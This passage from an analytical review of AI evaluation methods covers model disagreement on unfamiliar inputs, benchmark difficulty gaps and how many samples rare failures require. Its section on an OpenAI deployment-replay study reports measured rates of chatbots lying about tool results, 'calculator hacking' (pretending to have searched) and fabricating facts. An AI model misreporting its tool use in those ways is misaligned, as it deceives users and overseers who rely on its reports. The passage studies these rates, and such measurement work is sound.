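Hooker and colleagues describe the affected images as part of the "long tail", the many kinds of example that each occur rarely. The survey supports only the weaker conclusion that the images were often ambiguous or difficult and that some had bad labels. None of these properties shows that images of that kind are rare.

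Their tests on corrupted images provide better evidence about unfamiliar inputs, and they show that the accuracy lost to pruning depends on the type of corruption. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, networks with 90% of their weights removed were about 5% less accurate, in relative terms, than unpruned ones. The relative loss was 8% when the photographs were brighter and 40% when they contained shot noise, a kind of random speckling.

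### Familiar data often predict results on unfamiliar data

In many cases, models with equal scores on familiar data also score similarly on unfamiliar data, even though we would expect their scores to vary widely if training leaves so many solutions open. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods that look up the most similar training image to modern neural networks. They tested each model on data like its training data and on data that differed in some way.

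They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2). The points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. Across 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and on a newly collected version of it, R² was 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. For satellite photographs from later years, it was 0.984. The models did worse on the unfamiliar data, but their accuracy on the familiar data predicted how much worse.

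*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern for the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. Wherever accuracy followed a line, so did agreement, and for neural networks the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so agreement can help predict accuracy on unlabelled data. Where the line held, these predictions were off by 2 points or less on average. Agreement can still be useful when models are poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence doesn't match their accuracy. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such predictions, agreement ranked models almost correctly on two unfamiliar datasets where their confidence was unreliable (rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979).

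Disagreement that follows a straight line is predictable but can still be large. The last column below shows the disagreement predicted by Baek and colleagues' fitted lines for two models that disagree on 5% of familiar inputs.

| Unfamiliar data | R² of the agreement line | Predicted disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs from later years | 0.995 | 7.4% |
| New version of ImageNet | 0.993 | 9.3% |
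| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.996 | 11.7% |
| New version of CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.974 | 16.0% |

In these cases, disagreement rises by a factor of 1.5 to 3.2. The line is therefore compatible with more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. It conflicts only with the stronger claim that results on familiar inputs give no information about results elsewhere.

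### What the line implies about two particular models

R² measures how well a line fits a whole set of models, and a high R² is easier to get when their scores vary widely. Suppose the models' accuracies on unfamiliar data have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, and R² is 0.99. The typical distance from the line is then 0.5 × √0.01 = 0.05, or about 0.9 percentage points for a model with 90% accuracy. Two models with the same score on familiar data could easily differ by a point or two on unfamiliar data, which may be the entire gap between two leading models.

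Two models could also have equal accuracy on both datasets and still give different answers. Mania and Sra, as summarised by Baek and colleagues, explain the line by proposing that a weaker model rarely gets an item right when a stronger one gets it wrong. If that never happened, churn would equal the net accuracy difference, and equally accurate models would be right on exactly the same items. The ResNet-50 copies on ObjectNet had nearly equal scores but disagreed on half the photographs, so accuracy can be highly predictable even when individual answers are not.

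### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found datasets that did not fit the pattern. One was Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in images of tissue. Models that scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals scored between 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a new hospital. The hospitals stained and photographed their tissue differently, and the training data evidently did not determine how a model would respond to an unfamiliar stain.

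To explain why some changes preserve the line, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical case. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in d dimensions, and a model separates them with a flat boundary. The change multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ and also shifts them in a random direction. Then, with Φ⁻¹ for the probit transformation,

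Φ⁻¹(accuracy on changed data) ≈ (α / γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on original data),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. For example, if α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 95% accuracy on the original data has about 87.5% on the changed data. In many dimensions, a random shift is almost certain to be nearly unrelated to the direction in which any given model separates the classes, so it affects all the models about equally.

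The argument fails if somebody chooses the shift with knowledge of the models, because the shift can then target a feature that only some of them use. It can also fail if some models have already seen data that resemble the change, or if the change alters the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested the last case by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The fit was poor (R² = 0.44) when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

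Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can move in opposite directions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the tissue images to train ten networks that differed only in their seed. They then retrained each network's last layer 100 times, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that were slightly more accurate at familiar hospitals were less accurate at the new one.

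When Teney and colleagues plotted only the versions with ten passes and put all the networks on one chart, the inverse pattern disappeared. Earlier researchers may have missed similar patterns by making such choices. Scores on familiar hospitals varied little, though, and the pattern was clearest in an additional set of models that Teney and colleagues had trained to rely on different features. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

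Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative.

What separates these cases is how the change affects the cues a model could have learned:

| Effect of the change | Pattern across models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useful cues keep their meaning | Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data rises together | New version of CIFAR-10 |
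| Several cues worked in training, but some now fail | Equal scores on familiar data, widely different scores on unfamiliar data | BERT on swapped sentences |
| A cue that helped in training now misleads | Models that do better on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data | Birds on changed backgrounds |

Teney and colleagues also describe changes so severe that no cue remains useful and every model does badly. Rarity alone doesn't determine which of these patterns occurs. A request in an uncommon format may depend on the same cues as a common one. A small wording change, such as swapping the subject and object, can reverse the meaning of a cue.

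### Models that are wrong together

If every model has learned the same misleading cue, they will all give the same wrong answer to an unfamiliar input. In leaderboard data analysed by Kim and colleagues, some pairs of models shared nearly all their mistakes. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, although neither company has announced a connection between the models. For two related Llama models, the figure was 97%.

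A search that relies on disagreement can miss a region of inputs where models perform badly if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models get the same 80% of four-option questions about a little-known tax rule wrong. If they chose among the wrong options at random, those errors alone would make them disagree on 53% of all the questions. If they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, that figure would be only 2.4%.

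Forecasts are a useful test because the events haven't happened yet when the forecaster answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, whereas the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some events may have appeared in the models' training data, but removing the suspect questions left the average correlation almost unchanged.

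However, a high correlation doesn't always mean shared mistakes. If two forecasters reasonably give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 points. A fairer comparison would have people and models answer the same questions.

Neither result shows whether shared errors are more common on rare inputs than on ordinary ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a high rate of shared wrong answers in a specialised field, but without a matching figure for the same models in a familiar field, we can't tell whether specialisation caused the overlap.

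### Are language models becoming more alike?

Besides proving their theorem, Qiao and colleagues compared the behaviour of 32 models from six families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Each model answered the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. A separate model converted every response into an embedding, and the researchers averaged the distance between two models' responses to the same prompt.

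Most models (21 of 32) had their nearest neighbour in their own family. Later models were also closer to other families than earlier models were. This trend held with three alternative embedding models, which gave correlations between release date and distance from other families of −0.52 to −0.55.

The cause of the trend is less clear. GPT-2, from 2019, is the oldest model and by far the most distant, at 88.5 on average compared with 6.8 for the closest pair, so it probably makes the decline look steeper. Many prompts have one correct answer, so newer models would give more similar responses if they got more of them right. Each model answered each prompt only once, so random variation between responses also contributes to the distances.

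The result is also weak evidence about sparse regions. Developers have plenty of training data for exam questions, school mathematics and well-known reading tests. Models could converge on all 10,000 prompts and still differ widely on instructions in a dialect with few written texts. In terms of the theorem, a fixed set of familiar prompts keeps κ low, which limits disagreement only on prompts like those in the set.

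### Evidence from newer models

Direct comparisons of close-scoring language models on common and rare inputs would be more conclusive, but there is little such evidence. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) examines models trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. Each model was trained on problems from one of five difficulty levels and tested on all five. Their average scores were almost identical, but models trained on harder problems did well on easier ones, while those trained on easier problems struggled with harder ones. The averages therefore hid a real difference, though the levels differed in difficulty, not in how often people ask such questions.

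*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares systems that detect misinformation in Chinese social media posts. Two of them had average accuracies of 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% in their weakest subject areas. This 2.70-point gap is suggestive, but the lowest of several scores is especially sensitive to chance, and these detectors are much narrower than a chatbot. A better test would match common and rare tasks for difficulty, as the cipher experiments did, and count how often two models with similar scores disagree on each.

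### How much of all disagreement can rare inputs account for?

In the three-region example, the rarest 1% of traffic accounted for 24% of the disagreement, but only because its disagreement rate was 40 times that of the common region. The increases in these experiments are much smaller. Disagreement among D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers rose two- to threefold. Of the five lines in the table of Baek and colleagues' results, the one for snow gives the largest increase in disagreement, from 1% to about 6.5%. If a region with 1% of the traffic had a 6.5% disagreement rate and all other inputs stayed at 1%, that region would account for only 6% of the disagreement.

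The most extreme pair of BERT copies comes closer, with accuracies on swapped sentences that differed by 66 points. They therefore disagreed on at least 66% of those sentences, about ten times the average disagreement rate on MNLI. At that ratio, a region with 1% of the traffic would still account for only about 9% of all disagreements. A factor of 40 is possible, but none of these experiments reached it on natural data.

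Good evidence from image classifiers and small language models shows that models often disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. The increase is greatest when training allowed several shortcuts that give different answers on the new inputs. It can be small when useful cues still predict the right answer, or when the models make the same mistake. The evidence that current chatbots disagree more on rare inputs is weak, because experiments rarely separate unfamiliarity from difficulty or measure how often the inputs occur in use.

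## How does the choice of test items change what a benchmark can show?

A benchmark score is an average over test items, so a difference between two models on one kind of input affects their scores only in proportion to that kind's share of the items.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* works out the consequences for one feature of a question, its difficulty. Give each item a difficulty z from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and let s(z) be a model's expected score on items of that difficulty. With n items, the benchmark score is

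S = (1/n) · Σ s(zᵢ).

Each of a benchmark's n items counts for 1/n of the score, so the score depends most on the difficulty levels with the most items. The model's intended use has its own mix of difficulties, called the target distribution. A benchmark can mislead by weighting difficulties differently from the target distribution (measure mismatch) or by having no items in some range of difficulty (a coverage gap).

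### Two models that tie on one mix and differ on another

Suppose a benchmark contains easy questions, with z = 0.2, and hard ones, with z = 0.8. These invented scores show how the mix changes the comparison:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 96% | 94% |
| Hard questions | 40% | 58% |
| Benchmark (90% easy, 10% hard) | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Intended use (50% easy, 50% hard) | 68% | 76% |

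The models tie on the benchmark, but B is 8 points better in the intended use. The two comparisons can differ by an amount that depends on the distance between the two mixes. The 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the weight moved times the distance it moves. Here, 40% of the weight has to move from 0.2 to 0.8, so W₁ = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

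Let Δ(z) be B's expected score minus A's at difficulty z. The theorem is

|D_B − D_μ| ≤ L · W₁(ν_B, μ),

where D_B is the average of Δ under the benchmark's mix ν_B, and D_μ is its average under the target mix μ. L is the steepest slope of Δ, the most that the gap between the models can change per unit of difficulty. In the example, Δ rises from −0.02 to 0.18 over a distance of 0.6. If it rises in a straight line, L is 1/3 and the limit is 8 points, exactly the size of the error. The theorem also implies that if the models differ by more than L · W₁ in the intended use, the benchmark must rank them in the right order.

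Nobody knows L in advance. If B's advantage appeared abruptly between difficulties of 0.6 and 0.7, L would be 2 and the limit would be 48 points, too loose to be useful. To estimate L, an evaluator needs results at many difficulties, and a benchmark with gaps doesn't provide them.

Sampling error adds a second term to the limit. If a model answers each of n items k times, this term is √(2 ln 40 / nk) at 95% confidence, or about 12 points for 500 items answered once each. More attempts shrink this term but leave the error from the mismatch unchanged.

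### Changes that reruns cannot reveal

Coverage gaps lead to a stronger result. Put the items in order of difficulty and let G be the widest interval that contains none of them. Suppose further training improves a model by at least a over some interval of width w. The evaluator reruns every item k times before and after, and uses a test with a false-alarm rate of α. In the worst case:

- If w ≤ G, the probability of detecting the improvement is α for every k.
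- If w > G, the best test's probability of detecting it approaches 1 as k grows.

The first part holds because the whole improvement can lie inside the widest gap. In that case, every item has the same chance of success before and after training, so the two sets of results have the same distribution and no test can distinguish them. In the second part, the improved interval is too wide to fit inside any gap, so it must contain at least one item, and enough reruns will show that this item's success rate has risen.

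The number of attempts needed can be large. The test in the proof raises an alarm if the largest increase on any item exceeds √(2 ln(n/α)/k), where n is the number of items, α is the false-alarm rate and k is the number of attempts per item. With 30 items, a 5% false-alarm rate and 32 attempts per item, the increase has to exceed 63 points. With about 1,280 attempts per item, the threshold falls to 10 points. The test is conservative, but an improvement across many items can still go unnoticed at ordinary sample sizes.

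The first part is also a worst case, because real improvements often extend to nearby difficulty levels, where the test may have items. But its proof doesn't depend on difficulty. If a model changes only in how it answers questions in Welsh and the test has no Welsh questions, the results will have the same distribution before and after the change, however often the evaluator reruns the test.

### Estimating difficulty

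To place items on the difficulty axis, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance if the item is two units easier. For multiple-choice tests, the formula for these probabilities also includes the chance of guessing correctly.

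For most benchmarks, 12 open models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters answered each question 4 to 32 times. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the researchers used published results from 15 to 66 proprietary models. They then rescaled the item difficulties in each benchmark so that the easiest item was at 0 and the hardest at 1.

The paper uses this method instead of a simple failure rate so that difficulty will depend on which models fail, not only on how many. Without the guessing term, the formula doesn't achieve this. If every model answers every item the same number of times, an item that only the strongest model solves gets the same estimate as one that only the weakest model solves, as long as both have the same number of successes. The method then keeps the order given by failure rates and changes only the spacing between items, which matters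 for measuring gaps.

Removing any one of the 12 models barely changed the estimates (average correlation 0.99, lowest 0.91). This is good evidence that no single model determined the results, but a different set of models could still produce different difficulties. The researchers also tried versions with two or three kinds of ability, but most did not give stable estimates. Twelve models are probably too few to show whether difficulty can be measured on a single scale.

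### Mismatch and gaps in 25 benchmarks

The researchers had no data on intended use, so they compared each benchmark with a uniform target, in which every difficulty is equally common. Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. A selection:

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
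| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| GPQA-Diamond (expert-level science) | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |

HumanEval was the only benchmark that reached 0.10 on both mismatch and gap. The other nine benchmarks with a high mismatch had at least 272 items each, while six of the eight with a large gap had 50 or fewer. Making a test larger therefore tends to close its gaps without correcting its mix of items.

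Some of the gaps are no wider than chance would produce. If 30 items were placed at random along the axis, the largest gap would average about 0.13. The three AIME tests have 30 items each, and their largest gaps ranged from 0.119 to 0.179. Chance is a less likely explanation for HumanEval, whose largest gap is nearly five times the average for 164 randomly placed items. A small test can still miss a change that falls in one of its gaps, whatever caused the gap.

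### What the difficulty axis leaves out

The uniform target is a default for evaluators who don't know where two models differ. If the average difference along the whole axis is fixed but could be concentrated anywhere, only a uniform mix is guaranteed to preserve that average. But a uniform mix doesn't reflect how models are used. A bank's assistant may get a hundred easy questions for every hard one, and a test that matched its traffic would have a high mismatch by this measure. Uniformity also depends on the scale. Stretching the upper half of the axis would keep the questions in the same order but change both the mismatch and the gaps.

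Because rescaling always puts the hardest item at 1, the measure also can't show whether a benchmark lacks harder questions. A test of primary-school arithmetic could appear to have no gaps even though it contains no algebra.

Difficulty is also different from rarity. Items spread evenly across difficulty levels might all be in English or all about mathematics. The question about a dead relative's account may be easy and still fall in an area with no test items. To find such gaps, an evaluator has to group items by topic, language or another feature besides difficulty.

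The theorem about mismatch also applies to such groups, but with a different bound on the error. Languages have no natural order, so distance and slope are undefined. The error is instead at most the share of weight that has to move, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest values of Δ across the groups.

### Uneven performance within a benchmark

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, put two questions in the same cluster if a model gave similar probabilities to possible answers. On high-school subjects from MMLU, the clusters matched the real subjects moderately well (55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect).

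They then summarised the pattern of performance in one number, called HARMONY. For a cluster i with a share wᵢ of the items and accuracy aᵢ, they calculate

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − ā) / b)²),

where ā is the overall accuracy and b is a scale based on the spread of accuracies among the clusters. After making the values of p sum to 1, they measure how evenly p is divided among the k clusters:

H = −(1 / log k) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

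A score of 1 means p is the same for every cluster. The score is low when a few clusters supply most of the items or when accuracy in many clusters is far from the average.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that it varied widely between benchmarks. They also removed similar questions to make the benchmarks more balanced. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable, while accuracy on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often changed significantly. However, the procedure removed up to half the items from benchmarks with low HARMONY and as few as 5% from those with high HARMONY. Removing more items tends to change the score more, so the difference between BoolQ and PubMedQA may partly reflect how many items were removed from each.

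HARMONY is also hard to interpret because it depends on both the sizes of the clusters and the differences in accuracy between them. If a model is equally accurate in three clusters that contain 94%, 5% and 1% of the items, its average accuracy is correct for every cluster, but HARMONY is only 0.23 because the clusters differ in size. With three clusters of equal size, a model that scores 90%, 80% and 70% gets about 0.98, and so does one that scores 82%, 80% and 78%, because b grows with the spread. A model can therefore get a high value even when its accuracy differs by 20 points between clusters.

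The researchers also followed two OLMo 2 models through training. After an early dip, HARMONY rose steadily while average accuracy changed only slightly, so an evaluator who tracked only the average would have missed most of the change.

### Do rankings survive new items?

If the choice of items matters little, a new set on the same subject should rank models in roughly the same order. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested this for safety, privacy, factual accuracy and the refusal of harmless requests. They generated new items from outside sources, such as records of real AI incidents for harmful prompts and Wikipedia for factual questions, and compared the rankings with those from aiXamine, a collection of fixed tests.

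Kendall's τ measures agreement between two tests as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For safety, τ between the old tests and the new prompts was −0.016, so the old ranking predicted the new one no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 97.3% on the old tests and 68.0% on the new prompts, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from 85.6% to 99.1%.

Most of the disagreement came from the mix of tests in the old safety score, not from the new prompts. The old score averaged nine tests, of which seven measured whether a model refused harmful requests and two measured whether its output contained harmful language. Models that scored higher on the new prompts tended to score higher on the refusal tests but lower on the harmful-language tests. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, which means that about five in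 six pairs of models kept their order.

They argue that other safety leaderboards have the same problem, but their evidence from HELM Safety, an independent set of tests, doesn't support this well. On the ten models in both studies, HELM's overall average had a τ of 0.600 with the new ranking, and its refusal tests alone had 0.511. Leaving out the other tests made agreement slightly worse, though by only two of the 45 model pairs.

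New items revealed differences that the old scores had compressed. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the smallest scored 93.3% and the largest 92.2% on the old tests. On the new prompts, they scored 93.8% and 85.5% respectively. The wider spread is partly by design, because the method favours items on which models disagree. But items picked at random from the same pool still separated 85% of model pairs by more than one point, compared with 94% for the selected items.

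The top four models stayed in the same order on factual accuracy, but on privacy DeepSeek-R1 fell from second to eleventh among the 14 models shown. New items can therefore leave a ranking intact or change it substantially, depending on the behaviour being tested and how closely the old tests measured the same thing. These models all predate the current generation, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

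### Reweighting the items

An evaluator who knows how often each region occurs in use can correct for a mismatch between the test and deployment without writing new questions. Suppose a test has 100 items from each region in the three-region example, where the two models disagree on 1%, 6% and 40% of inputs. The plain average of those rates is 15.7%, but weighting each rate by its region's share of traffic gives the deployment rate of 1.64%.

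The correction reduces precision. The common region accounts for 94% of the traffic but only 100 of the items, so the standard error is about 0.9 points, compared with 0.7 for a random sample of 300 inputs from real traffic.

Reweighting can't help if a region has no items, because the calculation needs the disagreement rate in that region. If the rarest region had no items, its rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, which puts the overall rate between 1.24% and 2.24%. That range may be narrow enough for a statement about average use, but the evaluator would still know nothing about the rarest region. Rescaling the other two weights to add up to 100% would give an overall rate of 1.25%, but this assumes the missing region resembles the others. Adding a single item would hardly help, because the region's estimated rate would be either 0% or 100%.

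*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* includes an experiment with a crude form of reweighting that removes some items and keeps the rest at full weight. The researchers shortened each of eight maths benchmarks so that the difficulties of the remaining items were more evenly spread. They then compared each shortened test's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the average of the other seven benchmarks. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random gave 0.895. About 60% of the total gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three showed no change. The comparison was with other maths tests, so it doesn't show that the shortened versions better predict performance in use.

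### Reporting by region

Evaluators can report results separately for each input region without knowing what share of traffic each one receives, and doing so shows differences that an average would hide. In Deniz and colleagues' privacy tests, GPT-5 mini never revealed personal data when the prompt was written as a database query, but it did so 93.4% of the time when asked to paraphrase a confidential document.

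It is difficult to get enough items from rare regions. In the three-region example, even with 100 items from the rarest region, the 95% margin of error for its disagreement rate would be about 10 percentage points in either direction. A random sample of 300 inputs would contain only three items from that region on average. Dividing a test into many regions also produces false positives. If two models are equally good in all of 20 regions, testing each region at the 5% level will still find a significant difference in one region on average.

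### Adding items

The only way to fix an empty region is to add items to it. For gaps in difficulty, the 25-benchmark analysis introduces a method called BenchFill. It gives a language model existing questions near a gap and asks for variants with a difficulty at the middle of the gap. It then estimates each variant's difficulty from the answers of the same 12 models. The variants closest to the target difficulty become the starting points for the next round, for up to eight rounds.

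Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, compared with 18% for a simpler method that produced the same number of variants. Three questions with perfectly chosen difficulties would have reduced it by 35%. An automatic check rejected one question with a wrong answer, and human experts accepted all 24 final questions.

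To test whether filling a gap makes changes easier to detect, the researchers trained three models, one for each of three AIME tests, to improve at difficulties inside a gap. They found no significant gain for any model on the original 30 questions. After adding one BenchFill question to each test, they detected a gain for all three, and average scores rose by 2.4 to 3.7 points.

By those figures, most of the gain came from the added question, about 95% for the 2024 and 2026 tests and 73% for the 2025 test. The models' success rates on that question rose by about 72, 84 and 100 percentage points, with the last model going from solving it in none of 32 attempts to solving it in all 32. This fits the theory, since one item of the right difficulty revealed a difference that 30 others had missed. But training on a very similar problem would produce the same pattern, and an increase on one question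 is weak evidence of improvement across a range of difficulty.

Rewriting existing questions also keeps the new ones close to the originals. One BenchFill problem, for example, is a puzzle about six black rooks on an 8 × 8 chessboard, changed to seven rooks on a 9 × 9 board. Variants like this can fill a gap in difficulty, but they won't cover a subject or language that the original test lacks. To cover those, somebody has to know what is missing and write questions for it, or find examples in records of real use.

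## How many rare cases does a sample of real use contain?

A random sample of real use contains, on average, each kind of input in proportion to its share of traffic. An evaluator can therefore estimate how often a failure will occur in deployment without guessing which kinds of input matter. But failures that are rare in deployment are just as rare in the sample.

### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

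Suppose a model fails on a share p of all messages and an evaluator checks n of them, drawn independently. The chance that none shows a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The approximation holds when p is small. It depends only on np, the expected number of failures in the sample.

| True failure rate | Messages checked | Expected failures | Chance of seeing at least one |
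|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 200,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 | 95% |

The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no test fails. Setting the chance of no failures to 5% gives (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests without a failure. For 3,000 such tests, the limit is 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%.

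An evaluator who has seen a failure only once knows little about its rate. If it appeared once in 200,000 messages, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 1 in 8 million to 1 in 36,000. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 sightings, which means 20 million messages if the rate is 1 in 200,000.

Comparing two models also takes large samples. If one model fails 5 times per 100,000 messages and another fails 10 times, an evaluator needs about 470,000 messages from each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

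### What a clean sample leaves open

The failure rate in a small region can be high even when the upper limit on the overall rate is low. In the three-region example, 3,000 random messages include only about 30 from the rarest region, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate there. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 300,000 random messages, or 3,000 drawn from that region alone (stratified sampling).

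The formula also assumes independent tests. Suppose 600,000 messages come from 60,000 conversations of ten messages each, and a failure affects either a whole conversation or none of it. The evaluator then has only 60,000 independent tests, and if no failures appear, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 200,000.

A grader also has to recognise the failures, and one that misses half of them doubles the number of messages needed. False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are very rare. If a grader wrongly flags one good response in 10,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, it will raise about 20 false alarms for every real failure.

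The same failure rate can arise in two ways. A model might always fail on one prompt in 100,000, or it might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each prompt. Sampling one response per prompt can't distinguish these cases.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

A developer can use the traffic of one model to forecast the behaviour of the next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this. The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After release, the researchers checked the forecast by applying the same graders to real traffic.

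The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were types of prohibited content, such as harassment, and others were forms of misconduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

OpenAI's blog post about the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and have a 37% chance of containing none.

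### Forecasting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, which replays conversations, with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of tests made from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). When the researchers included the categories that Challenging Prompts did not cover, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

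Extremist content accounts for much of the gap. Three of the 13 cases involved it, and every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the challenging prompts about it, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. This is a weakness of a saturated test, but replay's three correct answers were based on very few sightings. For GPT-5.4, the estimate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000. In a sample of 200,000, that would be a rise from roughly one sighting to two, since the published rates include an extra half-sighting to avoid zeros.

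With extremism excluded, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes in prohibited content, replay was right in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither did much better than guessing.

### Forecasting the rates

Replay also gives a direct estimate of each rate. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

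These results look less impressive beside a simple baseline that forecasts GPT-5.4's rates by copying GPT-5.2's unchanged. Some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so a crude forecast can correlate well with the outcome. Calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the baseline. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. The largest error is a factor of 21 for replay and about 5 for the baseline.

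Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that replay would beat this baseline. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed result of K cases in N responses:

score = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N.

Lower is better. Replay had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly higher than the baseline's, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Five categories show how mixed the forecasts were (rates are per 100,000 responses):

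| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It was wrong about calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that the rate would fall sixfold, but it tripled.

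Common behaviours influence the average score most. Replay would have beaten the baseline on average if fabricated facts were excluded, but it would be equally justified to exclude lying about tools, where replay succeeded. The failed hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that replay is worse than assuming no change, though the study did not show an overall advantage.

Replay's error was smaller than the baseline's in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know before release which group a category belongs to. If replay forecasts a large change, the change could be real or an error in the simulation.

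A second registered hypothesis was that replay would estimate rates better than Challenging Prompts. The researchers converted scores on those prompts into rates by fitting a line for each category to results from only three earlier models. Replay scored better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047).

That p-value needs some context, because the researchers changed the forecasts and corrected the analysis along the way:

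| Version | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
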